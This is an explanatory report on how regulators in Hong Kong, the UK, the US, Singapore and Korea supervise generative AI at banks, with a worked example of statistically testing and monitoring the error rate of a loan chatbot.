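The HKMA calls the second group's main theme "A.I. vs. A.I.", meaning that one AI system checks another's work. For example, the bank could have a second model read each of the loan chatbot's replies, together with the customer's contract, before the customer sees the reply. The bank tells the checking model what to look for, how to score each reply and what format to answer in. It then collects the scores to find out where the chatbot tends to fail.

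A checker like this can do a lot of good even if it is imperfect. The chatbot that gives one wrong answer in a thousand and handles 10,000 questions a day makes about ten errors daily. If the checker catches 90% of them, customers receive about one wrong answer a day. If it also wrongly stops 1% of the correct replies, or about 100 a day, staff will have to review roughly 109 replies to find nine real errors. That may still be cheaper than having people check everything.

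The 90% is the weak point in this calculation. Two models that learned from similar text may misread the same clause in the same way, in which case the checker will approve the chatbot's error. A bank can test this by planting known mistakes among the replies and counting how many the checker catches. It should plant the kinds of mistakes its chatbot makes, since a checker that spots an absurd interest rate may miss a fee from last year's price list.

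Some participants in the second group also planned to prepare for fraud by attacking their own defences with deepfakes, which are convincing AI-generated images, voices or videos of real people. The group's trials were due to start in early 2026.

### Adding securities, insurance and pensions

In March 2026 the HKMA opened an enlarged programme, GenA.I. Sandbox++, jointly with the Securities and Futures Commission, the Insurance Authority and the authority that oversees the Mandatory Provident Fund, Hong Kong's compulsory workplace pension scheme. Marketing-Interactive's *HK launches GenAI Sandbox++ initiative for financial innovation* lists possible projects such as insurance claims handling, tools for pension savings, and checks on whether an investment suits the customer. Participants still get free computing power and comments from supervisors.

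The regulators announced the first group on 27 August. They chose 36 uses, involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners, from nearly 100 proposals, according to HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*. This group concentrates on AI agents, which will attempt whole processes such as opening an account, making a payment or settling a claim. Trials were to start later in the year, so there are no results yet.

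The participants will also test AI that supervises other AI systems' actions, which is harder than checking a chatbot's answers. A checker can hold back a chatbot's doubtful reply about a loan for a few seconds, and the customer will hardly notice. But an agent takes many steps to open an account, and a checker that examines them one at a time could find each step reasonable and miss that together they let in a fraudster.

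### The time savings that Hong Kong banks reported

The HKMA published results from its first group in October 2025. The figures in HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) are striking:

- Staff spent 30 to 80% less time preparing suspicious transaction reports, which banks file when they suspect money laundering, and the case descriptions that go with them.
- Processing a memo document took about five minutes instead of a day.
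- Producing what the HKMA calls "high-quality outputs" took 60% less time than with manual methods.

The participating banks supplied these figures and had good reason to report success, since they had spent months on the projects and the HKMA was going to present the results to the rest of the industry. The figures may still be accurate, because generative AI is good at drafting routine documents and large savings on such work are plausible.

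The HKMA's figures are hard to interpret because it describes the baseline only in general terms, such as manual methods or a day's processing, and does not give the number of documents, the number of staff or the banks behind each figure. A memo can take a day because it needs eight hours of work, or because it needs 20 minutes of work and spends the rest of the day in someone's inbox. Cutting the day to five minutes saves a lot of labour in the first case but very little in the second. The figures would also overstate the savings if the banks did not count the time staff spent checking the AI's drafts. An investigator might get a draft in minutes but need two hours to verify it.

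Results can sound more definite when others repeat them. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the 60% figure as a saving on risk assessment reports, which is more specific than the HKMA's wording. It also wrote that 86% of users rated the system favourably, but the HKMA reported that users rated 86% of the outputs favourably. These measures differ because a few enthusiastic users could have rated most of the outputs.

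Users also found more than 70% of the AI's credit assessments valuable as a reference. A loan officer would want to know whether the rest were merely unhelpful or wrong.

### What the Hong Kong trials found about errors

The HKMA recommends that banks track a chatbot's hallucination rate but gives no overall rate for the trials. The report contains details from individual projects, some of which are more informative than the headline figures.

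One bank adapted a model to write suspicious transaction reports. The model had 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The bank scored the drafts with two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a model's text with human-written text and run from 0 to 1. With better instructions and a few examples, the model scored below 0.02 on both. After the bank fine-tuned it on 1,000 sample reports, it scored above 0.86.

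This is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to write like the bank's investigators, but weaker evidence that the reports were correct, because both measures count matching words and phrases. A draft whose only error was to say that a customer received HK$900,000 instead of HK$90,000 would score almost perfectly. A human reader would have to check the amounts, names and dates separately.

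Another bank found that its own product names caused unexpected errors when it fine-tuned the model. It solved the problem by having the model write a placeholder, which other software replaced with the right name or value from an up-to-date database. The bank with the loan chatbot could do the same with its repayment fee. The model then couldn't make up the number, although it could still write the placeholder for the wrong loan's fee.

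Other problems were easier to miss. A bank building a question-and-answer chatbot found that its trial model performed better in some languages than in others, and then that its training material had gaps on certain subjects. It rewrote and extended the material. Another bank used a model to decide whether news and other records referred to a particular customer. The model did badly on cases it marked "not sure" because it had been given too few ambiguous examples, so the bank sent those cases to compliance staff and used their decisions to improve the model.

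The HKMA describes in detail how one bank tested its chatbot for bias, but doesn't report the result. The bank asked the chatbot pairs of questions that were identical except for one characteristic, such as the customer's age or nationality, and compared more than 500 answers for differences in content and tone. Other banks can copy the method, but they can't learn from this description whether chatbots of this type treat older borrowers worse.

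Banks in the trials reduced invented answers by giving the model the relevant documents with each question, telling it to cite them, and reducing the randomness in its choice of words. Several found that instructions alone were not enough. Through Project Noor, the HKMA is also working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, on tools for examining AI models.

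### Do sandboxes help the firms that enter them?

The best studies of sandboxes cover the FCA's Regulatory Sandbox, which took its first group in 2016. It let start-ups try new products on a limited number of customers, with a restricted licence and a case officer to guide them through the rules. More than 50 countries have since imitated it.

In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), mostly BIS economists, studied how much money these start-ups raised between 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA picks promising firms that might have attracted investors anyway, so simply comparing sandbox firms with others would be misleading. Because the FCA had admitted firms in five groups, the researchers compared firms that had already entered with those that would enter later, since both had passed the same selection. They also matched each sandbox firm with outside firms that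 were similar in age, industry and location and had a chief executive of the same sex.

Both methods gave nearly the same answer. After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more, or around $700,000, and their probability of raising any money rose by 50%. The effect was larger for small and young firms, and smaller where the chief executive had a background in financial law. More of the money came from foreign and first-time investors. This pattern suggests that the sandbox reassured investors who knew little about a firm, and that case officers helped managers who knew little about regulation. Most of the effect came within six months of entry. The journal version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

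The Oxford researchers Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) were less convinced that firms gained from taking part. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, they paired each sandbox start-up with another from the same industry and founding year. The sandbox firms did better than the firms they were paired with, but they did no better after the sandbox than before it. The FCA had probably chosen stronger firms to begin with.

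The Oxford comparison of fundraising used only 38 pairs, however, so it could easily have missed a 15% effect. The BIS comparison with later entrants also better separates the effect of the sandbox from that of selection, though not completely, because firms did not enter at random. The sandbox probably helped start-ups raise money sooner, but it is uncertain whether it made them better companies.

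Hellmann and colleagues also found that after a start-up entered the sandbox, more new firms appeared in its industry and raised more money. They suggest that other firms may copy an approach once they know the FCA accepts it. If so, what the regulator publishes may matter more than the help it gives participants.

### Why money raised is not safety

Investors fund firms they expect to be profitable, so a lender whose chatbot steered people towards expensive loans might well raise more money than one whose chatbot told them to borrow less. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledged that sandboxes were too new to measure their effects on consumers or financial stability, and the later findings on survival and patents don't measure those effects either.

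The speed of the effect should also worry regulators a little. If investors respond within months of a firm's entry, they are probably treating admission as a mark of quality before anyone has seen the test results. The HKMA warns that admission is not an endorsement, and the FCA's AI Live Testing does not include certification, but outsiders may not read the terms. If a bank mentioned the programme in its advertising, customers might trust its chatbot more than they should.

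The studies are even less informative about the large firms in the AI programmes. Barclays and HSBC don't need a regulator's approval to impress investors. For them, the benefit would have to be a better system or an earlier launch, and neither study measured either of these.

### How to get better evidence

The regulators could learn much more from these trials at little extra cost, starting by fixing the measures in advance. Before the loan chatbot goes live, the bank should write down what it will count, such as complaints, wrong answers about fees, and customers who asked for a person and didn't get one. It should also set the level at which it will switch the chatbot off. Otherwise it can look through the results and report whichever figure improved. In AI Live Testing, firms already monitor their systems against measures agreed in the second phase. The FCA could publish those measures,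 without naming the firms, before it publishes the results.

The bank also needs a comparison group. It could randomly send half of the customers who ask about loans to the chatbot and half to its staff, then have reviewers grade the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. If staff get 1% of answers wrong and the chatbot gets 0.5% wrong, reviewers would have to grade about 4,700 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A busy bank could collect these within days, though grading them would take longer.

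A comparison group would also show whether the programmes themselves make a difference. The FCA turned away 178 of the 199 applicants for the second Supercharged Sandbox. If it had chosen by lottery among all the applicants who met its standard, it could later have compared those admitted with those turned away, knowing that its own selection had not caused any difference. A lottery might admit a weak project and reject an excellent one, but the FCA could reserve some places for the projects it prefers and draw lots for the rest.

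Failures are harder to collect because firms have little reason to volunteer them. In 2025 some respondents asked the FCA for a safe harbour that would give firms some protection in return for sharing failures from AI Live Testing. Others wanted the FCA to keep the programme separate from its ordinary supervision. Both ideas would encourage honesty, but the protection should have limits. A bank that reports an error and repays the affected customers deserves lenient treatment, unless it knew about the error for months. Leaving out names won't always hide a firm's identity, because only one firm in a group of eight may be working on credit scores. The FCA could therefore wait and publish the failures of several groups together.

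Regulators should also follow up after a trial ends. The customer whom the chatbot misinformed about her repayment fee doesn't discover the mistake until she repays the loan a year later. She would have counted as satisfied in a six-month trial, and by the time she complains, the developer may have replaced the model. One and two years after the trial, the FCA and HKMA could ask each participant for its error and complaint figures and check whether the system is still running.

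## Checking and managing the risk that a model is wrong

A trial lasts a few months, but a bank may run a loan chatbot for years and needs to know throughout whether the answers are right. Banks already have a method for this, called model risk management, which they developed for formulas that estimate numbers, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Supervisors disagree about how much of it should apply to software that generates text.

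### The method banks inherited from 2011

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued joint guidance on model risk in April 2011. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, and banks in many other countries came to use similar guidance.

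The 2011 guidance deals with two kinds of failure. A model can be wrong, for example because of mathematical errors or poor data. A sound model can also be used for the wrong purpose, such as when a bank applies a credit-scoring formula built on salaried employees to self-employed farmers.

To guard against both, the bank lists its models and records what each one is for and who is in charge of it. It then ranks them by importance. A formula used to decide thousands of mortgage applications gets much closer scrutiny than one used to forecast how many staff a branch needs.

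People who didn't build the model then validate it. They check whether the design makes sense and compare the model's predictions with what later happened. If the model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default within a year and 5% did, the validators have found a problem. They need the expertise to understand the model, the independence to criticise it and the standing in the bank to get it changed. The American agencies call such scrutiny "effective challenge". After approval, the bank keeps monitoring the model, and the 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year.

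### Where a language model fits badly

The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A chatbot's reply about a repayment fee is text, even though the software calculates probabilities to produce it. A bank could therefore argue that the chatbot didn't belong in its model inventory.

The design is also hard to examine. A validator can go through the twenty or so variables in a credit-scoring formula and ask why each one is there. A large language model has billions of parameters, and its developer usually keeps the training data secret. The validator can study only what the bank added, such as the instructions, the product documents and the filters.

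Comparing predictions with outcomes doesn't work well either. A bank can check a credit score against whether the borrower eventually repays or defaults. But when the chatbot tells a customer that she can repay early without a fee, no event in the bank's data would show that the answer was wrong, so a person has to compare it with her contract. Two reviewers may also disagree about whether a reply that leaves out an exception is wrong or merely short.

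Validators normally expect a repeated test to give the same result. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) repeatedly gave five language models the same financial tasks, including with random word choice switched off. With randomness off, two small models produced the same output every time, but the largest, with 120 billion parameters, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs. The sample was small (the 95% interval runs from 3.5 to 36%), developers have since released much better models, and a model can be consistently wrong. Still, the result shows that a bank can't assume switching off randomness will make its chatbot's output repeatable.

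The hardest difference to manage is that customers decide what a chatbot is used for. A credit-scoring formula receives the same kind of data every time, but a chatbot will get questions about divorce, bankruptcy and a brother's unpaid loan, whatever use the bank approved. Customers therefore take the chatbot outside its intended purpose every day, which is one of the two failures that the 2011 guidance warned about.

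The method is still useful. A bank can list its language models, rank them, have independent people test them and keep monitoring them, and the main change it needs to make is to use different tests.

### The American replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps the basic method but is less demanding of banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the examiners' handbook on the subject and 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

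The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models or does business that community banks normally don't. In 2025, the OCC had already told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year.

The definition of a model is also narrower, now covering only "complex" quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. A program that calculates an early repayment fee from contract terms would therefore fall outside the guidance, although a mistake in it could overcharge every borrower.

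The agencies also gave up most of their power to enforce the guidance, writing that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or to operate in an unsafe or unsound way. An examiner can't fault a bank just for lacking a model inventory, but could step in if the bank was making large loans with a formula that nobody had checked for years.

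Banks also have more freedom over when they validate a model. They would generally do so before using it, but if the business need is urgent they can use it before validation, provided they understand its limits and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still applies to other kinds of AI, so it covers a system that learns to flag suspicious card payments but not a loan chatbot that uses generative AI.

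This is unfortunate in one respect, because the guidance's advice on models from outside suppliers is what a bank that rents a language model needs to follow. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a supplier may not share its code or data, but still recommend that a bank learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, and then check for itself that the model stays accurate.

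### What still governs a chatbot at an American bank

The agencies left each bank to choose suitable controls for generative AI through its own risk management and governance. By law, the bank must still operate safely and soundly and must not deceive its customers, so it can be liable if its chatbot misquotes a fee, whether or not the chatbot is classified as a model.

The agencies also promised a request for information about model risk, particularly in banks' use of generative AI and AI agents. The OCC said in April that the request would come "in the near future". A request for information only collects opinions, so banks would still have no supervisory guidance on their chatbots until the agencies had studied the replies and written some.

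The industry has also produced its own guidance. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes the Cyber Risk Institute's AI risk framework for financial services, to which KPMG staff contributed. A bank without any procedures could usefully start with this framework. But examiners do not have to accept it, and consultants who help write a standard can later charge banks to implement it.

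### Is the American exclusion a mistake?

There is a good case for excluding generative AI from guidance written for formulas. An examiner who applied that guidance literally might ask a bank to compare its chatbot's predictions with later outcomes. The bank would document the comparison at length without learning how often the chatbot misquotes fees. Detailed new guidance would also have become outdated quickly, because developers replace their leading models every few months.

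One objection to the agencies' explanation is that banks normally check new and fast-changing technology more closely than old technology, so novelty is an odd reason to say less about it.

The exclusion also means that the guidance can cover one tool but not another that does the same job. If a bank uses a statistical formula to estimate self-employed applicants' incomes, that formula is a model under the guidance. If the bank replaces it with a language model that estimates income from the applicants' bank statements, the replacement is excluded, even though its estimate feeds into the same lending decision. The credit-scoring formula that uses the estimate is still covered, and the agencies tell banks to consider the quality of a model's inputs. A careful validator would therefore examine the language model anyway, but would have no guidance on how to do so.

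The gap has little legal effect, because banks are not legally required to follow even the guidance that does apply to them. It probably matters more inside a bank. A validator who wanted to delay a chatbot could once cite a document that examiners took seriously, but now has to persuade colleagues without one. This should make little difference at a bank with strong controls, and more at a bank where the sales department usually gets its way.

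The agencies could have excluded only the old tests. A short statement that banks should list their generative AI, have it tested independently, and monitor it in use would not have gone out of date.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. Smaller British banks are outside the principles. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model performs poorly. Their definition of a model includes methods whose output is qualitative, so a chatbot can count as one, and large British banks have to work out how to validate it. There is no evidence yet that these banks' chatbots make fewer mistakes than American ones.

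### Singapore's guidelines for every kind of AI

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that firms should meet the expectations in two sections of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and in two more by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation worldwide, lists oversight and risk management systems under the 2027 date. The 2028 date covers controls over the life cycle of an AI system and the staff and technology needed to run it properly.

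This order makes sense because a bank has to know what AI it has before it can control it. But testing and monitoring are life cycle controls, so a bank that launched its loan chatbot on the day MAS issued the guidelines could run it for two years before MAS expected the bank to have those controls under the guidelines. MAS could still act under its other rules if customers suffered in the meantime.

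Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the main expectations for firms, which are to make clear who is accountable for AI, manage its risks from design to retirement, deal with the risks of AI from other companies, and do all of this in proportion to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) stresses that a firm is accountable for the AI in its services even if another company developed or operates it.

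The draft that MAS published in November 2025 explains the ranking in more detail. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, a law firm's analysis, gives three factors for rating each use of AI:

- impact, meaning the harm to the firm, its customers and others if the AI fails
- complexity, which depends on the technology, the data and how the firm applies it
- reliance, meaning how much the AI does by itself and how closely people oversee it

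The loan chatbot would score high on impact, complexity and reliance. A wrong answer can cost a customer money, the technology is complicated, and nobody reads the reply before the customer does. If the bank used the same language model to draft internal memos, the complexity would be similar, but the impact and reliance would be much lower because an employee would correct the draft. It therefore makes sense to rate each use of the model separately.

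Under the draft, firms should also keep enough records for an independent reviewer to understand the system and potentially reproduce its results. If a bank has recorded the chatbot's model version, settings, instructions and documents, the reviewer can rerun the same test and see whether the error rate is similar, even if the chatbot never repeats a reply word for word.

Hogan Lovells describes the guidelines as non-binding but thinks MAS is increasingly likely to look at AI during routine inspections. The firm sells advice on preparing for such inspections, but its prediction is still plausible because supervisors usually act on the expectations they publish.

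According to MAS, respondents to its consultation strongly supported an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. But ASIFMA (2026), an association of securities firms and other financial companies in Asia, objected that the draft's scope was too wide. The worry is reasonable, because many ordinary office programs now contain some AI, and an inventory that includes every spelling checker would make a loan chatbot hard to find among the trivial entries. The draft dealt with this by asking only for basic policies where AI is not an integrated part of a firm's business. Someone still has to look at each program to decide that it is trivial, but that takes much less time than validating it.

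MAS expects to consult the industry again in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance, as Tan reports.

### The MindForge toolkit and the banks' own handbook

In March 2026, MAS and the MindForge consortium published a toolkit that turns the draft guidelines into tasks. The law firm Linklaters lists the 17 "considerations" in the toolkit's executive handbook. According to several of them, the bank should assess what extra risks the developer's product brings, test the chatbot thoroughly before launch, write the monitoring and contingency plans in advance, and record later changes so that the right people review them.

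Singapore Law Watch's *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* describes a case study from the toolkit in which a firm tracks all its AI models in a central repository. The firm introduced its coding assistant, CodeBuddy, in phases, with people checking its work and strict controls on data.

Four days after the toolkit came out, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails, which are measures that prevent or limit harm from generative AI. According to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published*, the handbook draws on more than 30 uses of generative AI at the association's member banks. An accompanying spreadsheet describes each guardrail, when to apply it and how a bank might build it.

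The handbook's two worked examples cover summarising documents and writing code, where an employee usually sees the output first and can discard it. A bank that wants to offer borrowers a chatbot gets a good checklist from these documents, but it has to estimate for itself how often the chatbot will be wrong.

### Korea's seven principles and the FSS framework

Korea's guidelines of June 2026 cover every kind of AI too, but they are voluntary and much less detailed about testing. The table lists the seven principles as the FSC describes them, each with one step the bank could take to apply it to the loan chatbot.

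| Principle | What the FSC recommends | A step for the loan chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Chief executives and other executives pay close attention to AI and organise roles and responsibilities | Name an executive who can switch it off |
| Legitimacy | AI complies with both financial and AI law | Check its explanations against the rules on selling loans |
| Means of assistance | AI assists people, who supervise it and take ultimate responsibility for decisions | Let it explain loans but leave approval to staff |
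| Credibility | Data and models are credible | Compare its answers with real contracts |
| Financial stability | Firms minimise risks to the financial system at every stage, starting with design | Prepare for an outage at a developer that many banks use |
| Good faith | The consumer's interest comes first | Make sure it mentions a cheaper loan if the customer qualifies for one |
| Security | Firms set security standards and keep improving them | Test it with hidden commands |

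The principle that AI should only assist people is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. Employees cannot check every reply if the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day. The bank can realistically check a sample, set alerts for unusual answers and let staff take over difficult conversations. A supervisor who accepts this as human oversight should ask how large the sample is and how quickly staff respond.

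MLex's *South Korea revises finance-sector AI guidelines to reflect new risks* (2026) notes that the guidelines are also meant for non-financial businesses whose use of AI may affect financial transactions. These could include some AI developers, but the guidelines are voluntary, so the FSC has little power to make them comply.

The FSS risk management framework is supposed to help firms put the principles into practice. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Supervisory Service to Implement AI Risk Management in the Financial Sector* reports that the FSS announced it on 15 January 2026 so that firms could control AI risks by themselves. Lee of DigitalToday cites an April 2025 FSS survey of 118 firms, many of which had hardly started. Only five banks (25%), four insurers (7.5%) and one securities firm (2.7%) had a body that made decisions about AI, and about 85% of the firms had no AI ethics principles.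 Some of them may have had little AI to govern at the time, but a framework still seems to have been overdue.

Under the plan the FSS announced, a firm rates the risk of each AI service and applies stricter controls to the riskier ones. The firm should reconsider launching any service it rates as ultra-high risk. Like the guidelines, the framework is voluntary.

A risk rating helps a bank decide how thoroughly to test a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how often the chatbot is wrong. The rating also depends on who assigns it. A team that wants to launch before a competitor does may honestly judge the risk to be moderate, while a validator who has read the complaints would rate it high. The validator should therefore make the final decision, or two people should rate the chatbot separately and explain any difference.

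The FSI's planned evaluation of financial AI could give Korean firms an outside check from 2027. The Asia Business Daily reports that the institute based its criteria on the FSC's guidelines, the FSS framework, Korea's general AI law and international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management. The evaluation could help a savings bank that has no validators of its own, but the bank would still need to repeat the important tests itself whenever the model changed.

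### Testing the loan chatbot

The bank has entered the chatbot in its model inventory and rated it high-risk. The validators might call an answer materially wrong if it could change what a customer pays or decides. That would include a wrong fee or the omission of an exception that applies to the customer who asked, but not clumsy wording.

The validators ask the chatbot 300 questions, and two reviewers compare each answer with the contract. The reviewers find that six answers (2%) are materially wrong.

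Another 300 questions would probably have given a slightly different number, so the bank also needs a range. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for rates like this one, gives the range of true error rates that fit the result reasonably well:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of questions (300), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.9% to 4.3%. If each of the 10,000 daily conversations contains one answer, the chatbot gives roughly 90 to 430 wrong answers a day, and the best single estimate is 200.

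A simpler formula taught in introductory statistics gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6%, which is too low at both ends. It fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a range of zero to zero, as if the chatbot were certain never to make an error.

Suppose the validators had found no errors in their 300 questions. A chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of answering them all correctly (0.99 to the power of 300). The bank could therefore rule out error rates much above 1%, but not 1% itself, which would mean 100 wrong answers a day. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher upper limit of about 1.3%. A manager who reads only "300 questions, no errors" might overlook this uncertainty and conclude that the chatbot is ready.

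### Why the questions must resemble real ones

The formula assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of what customers will ask. But made-up test questions are usually clearer than what customers type, such as "can i pay it off early or do they charge me".

The mix of subjects matters as much as the wording. Suppose 60 of the 300 test questions were about early repayment, and the chatbot got five of those wrong (8.3%) but only one of the other 240 (0.4%). If early repayment makes up 40% of real questions instead of the 20% in the test, the same chatbot's overall error rate would be about 3.6% instead of 2%, or about 360 wrong answers a day.

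The bank can avoid much of this by drawing its questions from call-centre records, with names removed, in the proportions in which customers asked them. It should also add questions on subjects where a mistake would be expensive and report those results separately. With only 60 questions, the interval for early repayment runs from about 4 to 18%, which is too wide to be much use.

Even good call-centre records may leave out questions that people would ask a chatbot but be embarrassed to ask an employee, such as what happens if they miss three payments. The bank will only learn what those questions are after launch, so the validators need to update the test with real conversations. They should also keep some test questions secret from the team that builds the chatbot. If the team knows every question, it can fix those answers without improving the rest.

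### From test results to controls

Most of the errors are about early repayment, so the bank should start by having ordinary software look up the fee, as one Hong Kong bank did with its product names. For other questions, it can require the chatbot to cite the clause it used, and have a program check that the clause exists and belongs to the right loan. The chatbot could still explain a correct clause badly, so the validators have to test it again with new questions.

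Human review is too expensive to use for every conversation. If 4,000 conversations a day concern early repayment and an employee needs two minutes to check each reply, the work takes about 133 hours, or a full day for 17 people. Those employees could answer customers by phone instead. It makes more sense for staff to review only the conversations where the lookup fails or the customer has several loans or mentions trouble paying. Even then, a tired reviewer who has approved 200 correct replies in a row may also approve an incorrect one. Planting known mistakes is as good a test of these reviewers as of an AI checker.

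Low-risk uses need less checking. For a tool that drafts internal memos, a short test and a named contact for problems may be enough.

After launch, reviewers could grade 100 randomly chosen answers a day. After 30 days they would have graded 3,000, and if 2% were wrong, the confidence interval for the error rate would narrow to about 1.6% to 2.6%. The bank can compare that range with the shut-off level it set before launch. Shutting the service off at that level gets harder once thousands of customers use it and the call centre has cut staff.

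### Testing again when the model changes

When the developer releases a new version, the validators should test both versions on the same questions. Suppose the old version gets six of the 300 wrong and the new one gets 12. This doubling in errors does not by itself prove that the new version is worse.

Looking at which answers changed helps. Perhaps the new version corrected three of the old errors and made nine new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still happen about 15% of the time, so by the usual statistical standard the bank has not shown that the new version is worse.

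The bank shouldn't switch to the new version just because the test hasn't shown that it is worse. The test hasn't shown that it is as good either, and a wrong guess would harm customers. The validators should read the nine new errors. If seven of them come from misreading the same clause about variable-rate loans, the bank has found a specific fault that it may be able to fix. If the errors have nothing in common, the bank needs to test the model on more questions. It should also ask each question several times, since some answers may have changed only because the model chooses its words partly at random.

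The bank should run the same comparison when it changes its own instructions, replaces the product documents or launches a new loan, because any of these can introduce errors even if the model stays the same.

The bank has less choice when the developer withdraws the old version of a model on a fixed date. If the validators haven't finished testing the new version by then, the bank can let it answer simple questions about opening hours and documents, and send questions about fees to staff until the testing is done.

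## Protecting bank and insurance customers

Even a well-tested loan chatbot will give some customers wrong answers, and it can harm them in ways an error rate doesn't measure. The table lists the main harms and the Korean rule that most directly addresses each.

| Harm | Example | Korean rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | The chatbot says there is no early repayment fee | The bank must explain a loan's main terms correctly |
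| Unsuitable recommendation | It suggests a loan she can't afford | The bank must check her finances before recommending a loan |
| Unexplained refusal | It tells her only that she "did not meet our criteria" | The bank must explain an automated evaluation if she asks |
| Discrimination | A woman pays more than a man with the same finances | The bank may not discriminate unfairly in contract terms |
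| Misuse of data | Her remark about losing her job reaches an insurer's sales team | The bank generally needs her consent to use or share credit data |
| No way to reach a person | It repeats the same reply when she disputes a fee | People must supervise AI used in loan screening |

### The sales principles when software does the talking

Most of the duties that apply to selling loans come from the Financial Consumer Protection Act, which took effect on 25 March 2021 (Song, *Urgent Issue... Financial Firms and Authorities Restructure Workforce*). The act's six sales principles bind the bank whether an employee or a chatbot talks to the customer.

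The suitability principle applies when a bank recommends a product. The bank must find out about the customer's income, assets, debts and reason for borrowing, and it may not recommend a loan that doesn't suit her. A chatbot that lists every loan with its conditions is probably only giving information. If it tells her one is best for her, it is probably making a recommendation. The appropriateness principle applies when a customer chooses certain products herself. The bank must then warn her if they don't suit her circumstances.

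The third is the duty to explain. The bank must explain the interest rate, the repayment terms and any early repayment fee, give the customer a written explanation, and confirm by signature, recording or similar means that she has understood. A chatbot can answer questions about the written explanation, but the bank shouldn't use one to write it, because the wording could vary between customers.

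The other three principles ban unfair business practices, unfair solicitation and misleading advertising. An unfair practice might be making a loan conditional on buying insurance, or charging an early repayment fee more than three years after the loan began. Unfair solicitation includes misstating a product's terms.

The chatbot misinformed the customer about her fee. She repaid after one year, so the bank could in principle charge her. Even if the written explanation gave the correct fee, as the bank might argue, that doesn't undo a false statement that persuaded her to sign. If the bank broke the sales principles, the act also lets her end the contract without paying the fee, provided she asks within a year of discovering the breach and within five years of signing.

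In September 2021 the FSC told online platforms that some of the product comparisons they called advertising were brokerage and needed registration. It judged the comparisons by what the platforms did for customers rather than by what the platforms called them. The conduct standards that the FSC promised in December 2026 could apply the same test to chatbots.

The FSS has also raised the concern that a chatbot can limit customers' choices without saying anything false. It discussed this with ten firms' chief consumer officers in May 2026, according to Asia Economy's *CCOs as Well as IT Executives Are Responsible for Resolving IT Incidents*. The FSS asked firms to assess an algorithm's effect on users before introducing it and to set out in advance when a customer can cancel or claim compensation. It also told them to correct designs that lead people into mistakes and to provide for elderly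 and disabled customers.

### Loan screening under the AI framework act

Korea's AI framework act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, treats a chatbot that explains loans differently from a system that decides who gets a loan.

The chatbot is generative AI, so the bank must tell customers this in advance and label what it produces, unless the use of AI is already obvious from the service's name or screen. Loan screening is high-impact AI, meaning AI that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights (the EU's AI Act similarly classes credit scoring as high-risk). Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out what a provider of high-impact AI must do:

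- have a plan for managing risks and another for explaining the AI
- protect users and have people supervise the system
- keep documents showing these measures for five years
- publish the main points, with the names and contact details of the people in charge of supervision.

The chatbot can easily go from explaining to screening. Suppose it asks a customer about her income and tells her she is unlikely to qualify, and she gives up without applying. The bank records no application or refusal, but the chatbot has in effect screened her. The bank should therefore treat it as high-impact AI or stop it from predicting decisions. A bank that is unsure can ask the science ministry for a ruling.

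The penalties are small. Failing to give advance notice carries a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000). A provider that neglects the high-impact duties can be fined only if it disobeys a corrective order. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties are already in force, but until late January 2027 at the earliest, an ordinary borrower who gets no explanation can't expect the ministry to fine her bank.

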